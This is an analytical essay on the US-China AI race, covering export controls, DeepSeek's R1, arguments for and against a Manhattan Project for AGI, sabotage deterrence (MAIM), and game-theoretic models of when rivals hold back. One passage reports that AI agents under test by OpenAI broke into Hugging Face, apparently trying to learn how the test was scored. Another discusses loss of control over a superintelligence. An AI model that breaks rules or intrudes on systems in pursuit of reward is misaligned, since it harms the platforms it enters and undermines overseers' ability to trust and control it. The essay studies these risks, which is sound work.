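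The United States has meanwhile had to extend the controls to keep them working. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and not only because of smuggling. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres abroad that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries from which chips might be diverted, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

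### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a model that anyone could download. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, 130 days after OpenAI had released a preview of o1. DeepSeek said that the final training run of the model underneath R1 had used 2,048 of Nvidia's slower export chips and cost $5.6 million. The figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, but it was far less than most people expected. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a one-day record.

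Opponents of the controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed or had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had bought its chips legally before the rules tightened, and that its owner had about 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the controls began. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to IT Brief UK. Efficient methods do not settle the argument, because a company with more chips can use them to train a larger model.

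Later Chinese models are a better test of self-reliance. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 in April 2026, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham examines whether such claims are technically plausible and how close China is to training its best models entirely on domestic hardware.

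It is hard to find an American decision that R1 alone caused, despite the loud reaction to it. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, so they must have been planning it for months. OpenAI released a new reasoning model four days after Altman promised on 27 January to "pull up some releases", but the company had already said in December that the model would be ready around the end of January. R1 may have had more influence on politicians, who could now point to a Chinese laboratory only a few months behind.

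### Can talk of a race create one?

Years before DeepSeek, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned against describing AI development as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* argued that this rhetoric was dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing. People who believe they are in a race have less patience for safety work and regulation, and they treat foreign researchers as opponents, which gives the other side a reason to race. An actual race adds the danger of cut corners and conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI instead as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

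According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further and argued that the United States and China are not currently in a real race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that there is a race to AGI, and notes that some of the talk of a race is useful to those who repeat it. OpenAI, for example, has opposed rules on copyrighted training material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China.

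The counterargument is that the competition was real whatever people called it. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing its goals for leadership. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, calls the contest between the two countries "genuinely first-past-the-post".

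For the companies, this reply is mostly right. Google could see for itself that it was in a race when ChatGPT threatened its search business. But Altman's 2015 email relied heavily on the belief that someone would build AGI anyway, which turned a worry about AI into a reason to build it.

The export controls are the best evidence for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument as it applies to governments. If Triolo is right, fear that China would reach AGI first helped to produce the controls, which then gave China a stronger reason to build an independent chip industry. But officials also had military reasons that did not depend on AGI, and the controls have not visibly pushed China into a race for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In November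 2024, a US congressional commission had nevertheless recommended a national programme to reach AGI first.

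## 2024 to 2025: the dispute over a Manhattan Project for AGI

Five months earlier, in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published the best-known argument for such a programme, a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) noted that he invests in AI, so he had a financial interest in the boom he predicted.

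### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would act like billions of tireless scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He attributes that result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce one just as lopsided. He suggests such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, if better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

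Aschenbrenner thought China was behind but could catch up by building faster and stealing American algorithms. Its 7-nanometre chips were good enough, and in a decade the country had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. America's main advantage was its algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he considered laboratory security so weak that China could take them, and he expected the key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months.

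He also argued that a long lead would make AI safer. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a dangerous moment or move much of its computing power to safety research, but a two-month lead would allow neither. He dismissed a treaty as fanciful. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s left each side with thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated could gain little, but if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme could win outright. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting safety rules.

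Aschenbrenner's objection to a treaty is sound but limited: threats of later punishment cannot deter a party that would win permanently by cheating. His argument about theft, though, supports securing the laboratories more than racing to build AGI. Better security would preserve the American lead without threatening anyone, much as bomber shelters would have in 1960.

The safety argument for an American sprint depends on the United States keeping its lead. If China responds by speeding up, the United States may end up no further ahead and with less time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of that concern in the Trump administration.

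Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", meaning the Chinese Communist Party, and advised the United States to assume that it would. He did not claim that China was already racing. He thought soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar data centres would prompt China to do so whatever the US government did. If he is right, US restraint would only briefly delay a Chinese effort. But if China would otherwise have remained a relaxed follower, a US sprint would itself cause China to race.

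### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. Its first recommendation in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

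*Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (Cleveland, 2024) said the commissioners had unanimously approved the report and its 32 recommendations. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover". He said the Commission had mostly left it to the executive branch to work out how to achieve this.

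Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave the reason more bluntly, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely writes that the Commission's nearly 800-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation that the United States should race to build it. The Commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success".

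Lovely also found basic errors, including references to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The report's definition of AGI covers both systems as good as people and systems better than the sharpest minds at every task. A programme that stopped at human-level systems would be very different from one that went on to build the second kind, which is close to superintelligence.

The Commission could have made a better argument without Helberg's claim. If the loss from being beaten is large enough, a government can justify racing without proof that its rival is racing. But it then has to estimate how likely the rival is to be racing and how a public American programme would change that likelihood, and the Commission estimated neither.

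A recommendation is also not yet an early commitment, because whoever makes it gives up almost nothing. The United States has since sent mixed signals. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but also note that his administration let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a government determined to keep its rival from getting AGI would be unlikely to do.

### The Manhattan Trap, premise by premise

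A month after the Commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons to avoid one. They accepted two of those assumptions for the sake of argument.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. For superintelligence to give that advantage, they say, its capabilities would have to rise very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. From these assumptions they derive three dangers: attack, loss of control and concentrated power.

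James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the United States could lose the race and still be protected by its nuclear weapons, so his objection does not support racing. But it does limit what Katzke and Futerman have shown, because someone who wants to lead in AI for ordinary economic or military reasons can accept their whole argument. They say themselves that a general technological lead does not require a race to superintelligence.

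A state that would be at the mercy of a rival's superintelligence has a reason to attack the rival's project before it is finished, by hacking it, bombing data centres or worse. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide the project, but its size and power use would probably give it away. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Espionage does not help either, because China would keep up if it could steal the results and would have more reason to attack if it could not.

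Aschenbrenner feared that China would recognise the importance of AGI later, and it is consistent to race now against a future competitor. The reply that China is not yet aware of the stakes therefore doesn't refute him. A better reply is that a giant programme with "Manhattan Project" in its name would be an effective way to alert China to them.

It is uncertain whether a nuclear power would attack another's data centres. Suppose the follower considers domination by the leader as bad as nuclear war, sees a 20 percent chance that the project will lead to domination, and gives an attack an even chance of stopping the project. An attack then reduces the risk of domination by 10 percentage points, so it makes sense only if the chance of nuclear war is below 10 percent. If the follower can see that the leader's AI is rapidly improving itself and puts the chance of domination at 80 percent, it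 should accept up to a 40 percent chance of war. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar judgement without numbers. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

Aschenbrenner largely conceded the danger. He wrote that the initial incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous" and that the contest had a real chance of ending in a world war.

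Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a superintelligence able to overpower every army would be catastrophic. The sudden jump in capability needed for a decisive advantage would, they say, leave little time to learn how to control such a system, and competition takes time and money away from that work. They do not estimate how likely people are to lose control.

This is the most convincing of their three steps, though a leader with a long, secure lead could still slow down, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Current systems give some reason for worry. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that AI systems already break rules in pursuit of reward.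 The agents were far too weak to defeat an army, but OpenAI had not foreseen what they would do.

A Manhattan Project for AGI could concentrate power, because whoever controlled a superintelligence that could defeat foreign armies could also defeat any opponent at home. Aschenbrenner trusted the American constitution to prevent abuse. Katzke and Futerman replied that checks and balances depend on no single group being able to overpower the others, and that a hurried, secret project would give courts and legislators little chance to build new checks.

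If private companies are going to develop superintelligence anyway, it is less clear that a government programme would be worse in this respect, because a programme that answers to Congress might spread control more widely than a company that answers to its chief executive. This danger also may not worry both governments equally. American leaders might avoid a technology that threatens democracy, but an authoritarian leader could find the same power attractive, as long as no rival within the regime controlled it.

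### Is it a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table mistakenly swaps these last two figures.) If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint has an expected value of 10*p* and racing has an expected value of 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. They therefore think even quite poor verification could be enough.

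That result depends on being left behind being only 1 point worse than a mutual race. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, because it would put a state at its rival's mercy, *p* would have to be above 58 percent. But Katzke and Futerman can reply that the race itself is a catastrophe. If a mutual race is worth −9, the threshold falls back to 11 percent. The worse it is to be left behind than to be in a mutual race, the better verification has to be.

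The example also assumes that racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. If the United States thought that winning alone was worth 12, it would race even if it were certain that China would hold back, and the game would no longer be a trust dilemma. Aschenbrenner seems to rank winning alone above mutual restraint. His dispute with Katzke and Futerman is therefore mostly about whether victory would be good for the winner, and the game is a trust dilemma only if both governments doubt that it would be.

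Katzke and Futerman admit that a state that only wants to survive may still build a superintelligence. For example, the United States might face a 10 percent risk of losing control if it built one and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if it did not. If it considered these two outcomes equally bad, it should build. An agreement that cut China's chance of building to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

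Such an agreement would depend partly on being able to tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. But companies also use the largest data centres for commercial chatbots, so finding one does not reveal its purpose. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would be harder if algorithms improved or training were spread over many sites.

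In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a way around part of this problem. They want leading governments and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by requiring separate hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to rich markets. The cartel could help inspectors recognise an AI weapon, but would do less about a civilian laboratory whose next model turned out to be decisive.

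Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader argument in *Against racing to AGI* that does not depend on a decisive advantage. They think racing raises the risks of nuclear instability and unsafe AI, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, partly because of espionage. They also think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. Their conclusion that nobody has an interest in racing is too strong if cooperation fails, because a government's alternative to racing would then be getting left behind.

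### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring any state from making a bid for AI dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with espionage and covert hacking of the state's training runs and, if necessary, escalate to attacks on its power plants and data centres.

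Hendrycks and his co-authors opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI for the same reason. They expected China to see it and respond, and doubted that a rival would accept permanent inferiority. They wanted governments to make their threats clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Rendall and colleagues also quote the warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials afraid of losing might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

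MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can wait until after an attack to retaliate, and everyone would know that the attack had happened. A saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, based on evidence about what is happening on the rival's computers. The threat of sabotage is useless once the project has succeeded, but a saboteur that acts too early may start a war over what would have been an ordinary commercial product.

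The less a state values mutual restraint, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it from racing. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 8 to a state, a sabotaged one is worth 0 and mutual restraint is worth 7. A chance of sabotage above one in eight is then enough to deter the bid. If restraint is worth only 3, perhaps because the state does not expect it to last, the chance has to be above five in eight. MAIM is therefore least reliable against the governments that have the most to gain from racing.

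Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would stop a determined project. A laboratory can keep copies of its models and spread its computing over many sites, so a successful attack may delay the project by only a few months. Deterrence also requires reassurance that a state which holds back will be left alone, but if sabotage is cheap and hard to trace, a rival may sabotage that state anyway.

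Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers how a state could avert such attacks on its own AI by hardening and concealing its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring the rival through openness or shared technology. The threat of retaliation is weak when nobody knows who carried out the attack. Hardening and hiding data centres protects their owner but also looks like preparation for a bid for dominance, which recreates the security dilemma.

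Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the same volume about whether speed makes this worse. Kreps fears a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, and argues that a fast and open race could be more stable because it would end the guessing. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, since companies in a hurry already cut corners, and a state that feared for its deterrent might strike first. Kreps's argument depends on the racers being open with one another, but a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to hide its progress, which favours Brundage's view.

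### Did China have an AGI project to beat?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies, and that many who promote the story of a Chinese race stand to gain from it.

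Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of an AI race reached the government. After ChatGPT, some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would have a lasting advantage. Combined with existing worries about China, these beliefs implied a race. An essay in The Wire China calls the resulting story powerful but misleading.

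A financial motive does not make a claim false, so the evidence from China matters more, and in 2024 most of it suggested that the state was not racing to build AGI. China's 2017 AI plan aimed for an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely found to be only slightly above ordinary market forecasts. A country that expected AGI by then would have expected a far larger industry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see nothing like the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies were giving away their best models.

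The physicist Steve Hsu got a similar impression from meetings with Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. According to a summary that Lovely reprints, Hsu found "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and then make the product more cheaply, and nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear approval from the top. This account is second-hand and based on one person's conversations, but Hsu has long predicted that China would overtake the West in technology, which makes him an unlikely source for it.

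Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal. Alibaba said the same of itself in February 2025, when it promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry in January 2025. The government also reportedly told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues also cite reporting from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

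Most of this evidence concerns companies or support for the whole industry. It shows that Chinese firms, like American ones, were competing to build AGI, but not that the government had a programme to reach AGI first. In August 2025 the State Council's main AI plan set targets for how widely the economy should use AI, but no date for AGI. A secret project is still possible. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for about sixteen years, although a frontier AI project would probably be harder to hide because it needs much more electricity than a laboratory that grows bacteria.

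China's ability to react is easier to establish than its intentions in 2024. Even if its government was content to follow the United States closely, it had skilled engineers, a large chip industry and cheap electricity, and it could change its mind. A rival that is content to follow gives the United States little reason to sprint, but China would be well placed to respond if the United States sprinted anyway.

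### When an early commitment backfires

The dispute over a Manhattan Project for AGI and the older cases suggest five conditions under which committing to win produces a worse result than waiting.

1. The rival was not already racing. If it was, the commitment may speed up the race but cannot have started it.
2. The rival sees the commitment. The Soviet leadership began its crash programme after Hiroshima, when everyone could see that the bomb worked.
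3. The rival can copy the work or build its own version. Knowledge of AI spreads quickly, although the best chips do not.
4. The rival cannot afford to quit. Unlike a firm in a patent race, a state that expects domination loses heavily by giving up.
5. The lead is too short to use. This is the force of Gwern's question about what the winner would do next.

The first four conditions turn a commitment into a race, and the fifth makes winning that race worth little. If any of the five doesn't hold, the commitment may still be worthwhile. For example, if Germany had been able to watch Britain outbuild it without feeling less secure, Tirpitz might have stopped the naval buildup in 1906.

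In 2024, the evidence on Chinese intentions mostly supported the first condition, at least for the government. The second would almost certainly have held, since Congress would have had to vote on the programme's budget. The third was partly true, because export controls limited China's computing power but not its access to ideas. The fourth follows from the racing argument itself. If superintelligence would give the United States complete dominance, China could not accept coming second. Nobody knew whether the fifth was true. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months might be enough, while Fearon doubted that any lead would suffice.

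### A worked choice

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes the central claim of the racing argument as a bet that a sprint is America's best option "even if it triggers an adversarial counter-reaction". To use invented numbers to illustrate what that bet requires, suppose the leader values an uncontested lead at 8, no race at 7, a contested race at 2, and starting late against a rival already racing at 0. Having no race is worth nearly as much as an uncontested lead because it brings most of the benefits of AI without the hurry.

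Let *q* be the probability that the rival is already racing, and *r* the probability that a sprint would provoke a rival that is not racing to start. If the rival is already racing, a sprint is worth 2 and holding back is worth 0. If it is not, holding back is worth 7 and a sprint is worth 2*r* + 8(1 − *r*) = 8 − 6*r*.

When the leader knows that nobody else is racing, a sprint is worthwhile only if 8 − 6*r* is more than 7, so *r*, the chance of provoking a race, must be below one sixth. That is hard to achieve if the rival would be able to respond with probability 0.9 and would refuse to quit with probability 0.95, because the chance that it noticed the sprint would then have to be below about 20 percent. A 95 percent chance seems more realistic for a programme that Congress debates in public, and it would make the chance of provoking a race about 81 percent.

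Now suppose that the leader is unsure about the rival and that *r* is 80 percent. Against a rival that is not racing, a sprint is worth 3.2, which is 3.8 less than holding back. Against one that is, it is worth 2 more. The sprint pays only if 2*q* is greater than 3.8(1 − *q*), which means that *q* must be above 3.8/5.8, or about 66 percent. In general, with these payoffs, *q* must be above

(6*r* − 1)/(6*r* + 1)

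The threshold is 50 percent if *r* is one half, and 71 percent if the sprint is certain to provoke a race.

Different payoffs can change the answer completely. The table shows the results when one or two payoffs change and the rest stay the same.

| Payoffs | If nobody else is racing, a sprint pays when *r* is below | If *r* is 80%, a sprint pays when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| As above (8, 7, 2, 0) | 17% | 66% |
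| Starting late is worth −10 | 17% | 24% |
| A contested race is worth 0.5 | 13% | 91% |
| Starting late is worth −10 and a contested race −5 | 8% | 65% |
| Starting late is worth 1.5 | 17% | 88% |
| An uncontested lead is worth 6 | never | 68% |
| A world where nobody races is worth 3 | 83% | 0% (always pays) |

Aschenbrenner's argument roughly matches the row in which starting late is worth −10. If falling behind means domination, a one in four chance that China is racing is enough to justify a sprint. Katzke and Futerman would object that this payoff can't be lowered without also lowering the payoff for a contested race, because a technology that makes defeat so terrible also makes the race more dangerous. If a contested race is worth −5, the chance that China is racing must again reach 65 percent to justify a sprint.

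The last row represents someone who thinks the rival will start racing within a few years whatever the leader does. In that case, a world in which nobody races would be temporary, and the leader does better to sprint even though this will probably provoke a race. Much of the case for racing rests on this belief, which is harder to test than a claim about what China is doing now.

A leader can also improve its position without sprinting, by watching the rival closely and keeping its chips, engineers and power supply ready so that it loses less if it starts late. If the payoff for starting late rises from 0 to 1.5, the required probability rises from 66 to 88 percent. Holding back would have meant waiting for better evidence of a Chinese wartime government programme before adding an American one. American AI development could have continued in the meantime, since private companies were already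 paying for it.

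## December 2025 to November 2026: models and experiments on when rivals hold back

In the invented example of a sprint, the rival's reaction was a fixed probability. Four models published between December 2025 and November 2026 instead derive each side's behaviour from what it could win, how much a catastrophe would harm it and what it expects its rivals to do. In one model, rivals never hold back, however bad the catastrophe would be, but in another they slow down without a treaty if the risk is high enough. Researchers have also begun to study how people and language models behave in simple versions of the race.

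### When both sides would share the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, studies two powers that could each deploy AGI. Only one of them gets to do so, and it cannot undo the decision. Let *V* be the value of a working AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the probability that it is safe and *D* the loss that a catastrophe would inflict on each side. If the AGI is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of its value. The expected payoffs are

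leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). Deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), a threshold that, unlike the first, rises with *D*. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because there each side would rather deploy than follow even though it expects to lose by deploying.

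Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, the follower gets nothing and each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Leading beats following once *V* is above 12.5, but deployment is profitable only above 37.5. If *V* is 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each side would rather lead than follow. If each side would instead lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second rises to 262.5, so the incentive to lead is unchanged but acting on it does more expected harm.

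Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so the full harm of a nuclear war is a reason not to strike. In the AGI model, holding back gives no protection, because a mistake by the rival would ruin both sides.

Danger can even speed up deployment if each side thinks it is the more careful one, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in some form when they began. Suppose a power believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then has an extra benefit of 0.1 × *D*, which is 10 in the example, equal to the cost of deployment. The power would then rather deploy an AGI of any value above zero than let its rival deploy one, and with a larger *D* it would deploy even a worthless one.

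Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a developer to post a large deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed a system without a safety certificate. That loss would fall on the leader alone, so it would not cancel out. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make the leader wait as long as society would want. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much if *D* is global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. The second remedy is to promise the follower part of the prize. In the example, a 40 percent share would be enough, and with an equal split nobody would gain by going first. Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with verification, because otherwise a follower that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

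### When too many firms compete

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that, unlike Tan's two powers, choose how risky their systems are by dividing limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

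When more than a critical number of firms compete to build AGI, even the winner's expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with a few firms competing, the winner can expect 80 − 40 = 40. If the risk rises to 40 percent with many firms, the winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20. But a firm that loses the race can expect −80, and quitting would not stop the others. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

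More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Beyond the critical number of firms, they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few competitors. Whether today's industry is above the critical number depends on how much its leaders value winning and fear disaster, and nobody has measured either.

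Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Tan about one firm acting alone. In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A cautious public project can have a similar effect. The model could also explain why company heads warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it. A rule that binds everyone would relieve pressure they cannot escape alone. Having fewer competitors would also reduce the pressure in this model, a conclusion that suits the existing companies.

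### When the leader can slow down and speed up again

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, rather than taking a single final step. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a catastrophe can strike at any moment, and the hazard may grow with how far above it the firm is. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

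Until then, both firms earn profits continuously. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Both firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level race until they reach the safety threshold and then advance along it together at speed *g*. If they are a little above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up. A firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader may also race for a while, but then it slows or stops and lets its rival draw level.

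The case of a constant hazard *λ* above the threshold shows where the boundaries come from. Two firms racing from the threshold see their profits grow at *α* − *β*, but each year they may lose everything, so racing is worth 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) times current profits. Pacing brings slower growth and no danger, and is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)). Pacing is at least as good when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

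Below this boundary, both firms prefer racing and neither would stick to pacing. A second boundary applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth in its own profits but avoids the hazard *λ*, so it gains by slowing alone when *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*. Above this second boundary, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between the two boundaries, both are equilibria. When the hazard grows with distance, the same boundaries apply to an equivalent constant hazard, the one that would give racing the same value.

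The table uses invented annual rates, compounded continuously: *α* = 80 percent, *β* = 50 percent, *r* = 35 percent and *g* = one half. With these values, the boundaries are 15 and 40 percent a year. The last column gives the longest time firms could hide new capabilities from each other without causing pacing to collapse.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium if capabilities are visible | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
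|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing | None |
| 16% | 4.8 | 5 | Either | 2.4 months |
| 20% | 4.0 | 5 | Either | 12 months |
| 25% | 3.3 | 5 | Either | 25 months |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5 | Pacing | Any length |

The firms face a version of the trust dilemma in the middle region. Racing survives in a smaller region if the firms are more patient or safety research is faster. If the safety threshold rose at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the boundaries in the example would fall to 7.5 and 20 percent.

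A firm that races in secret builds a lead before its rival can react, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Undetected cheating weakens restraint in repeated games for the same reason. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time it takes a rival to find out. When capabilities are hidden, it also remains possible for both firms to race, however high the hazard. If two firms are level and racing, and one slows down, the other still determines how dangerous the frontier is, so the firm that slowed loses profits and gains no safety.

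Firms may also wait too long to slow down. At a hazard of 25 percent in the example, two equally advanced firms would pause if safety research needed up to about 14 months to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because existing systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause and the firms would lose too much growth by waiting.

The model's main limitation is that its firms care only about their own profits. In the first row of the table, they accept a 10 percent risk of catastrophe every year. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also counted the harm to others would pace more readily. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that everyone can see where the safety threshold is, but real companies disagree about how dangerous their own systems are.

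### Why the two models disagree about danger

Tan finds that danger never makes rivals hold back, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it does when it is great enough. The two papers start from different assumptions about what a side achieves by holding back.

In Tan's comparison, one side is going to deploy, so a side that holds back cannot lower the risk and only gives up the prize. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the leader sets the risk and can remove the danger by slowing down. If the rival keeps racing, the leader can speed up again, having lost only some of its advantage.

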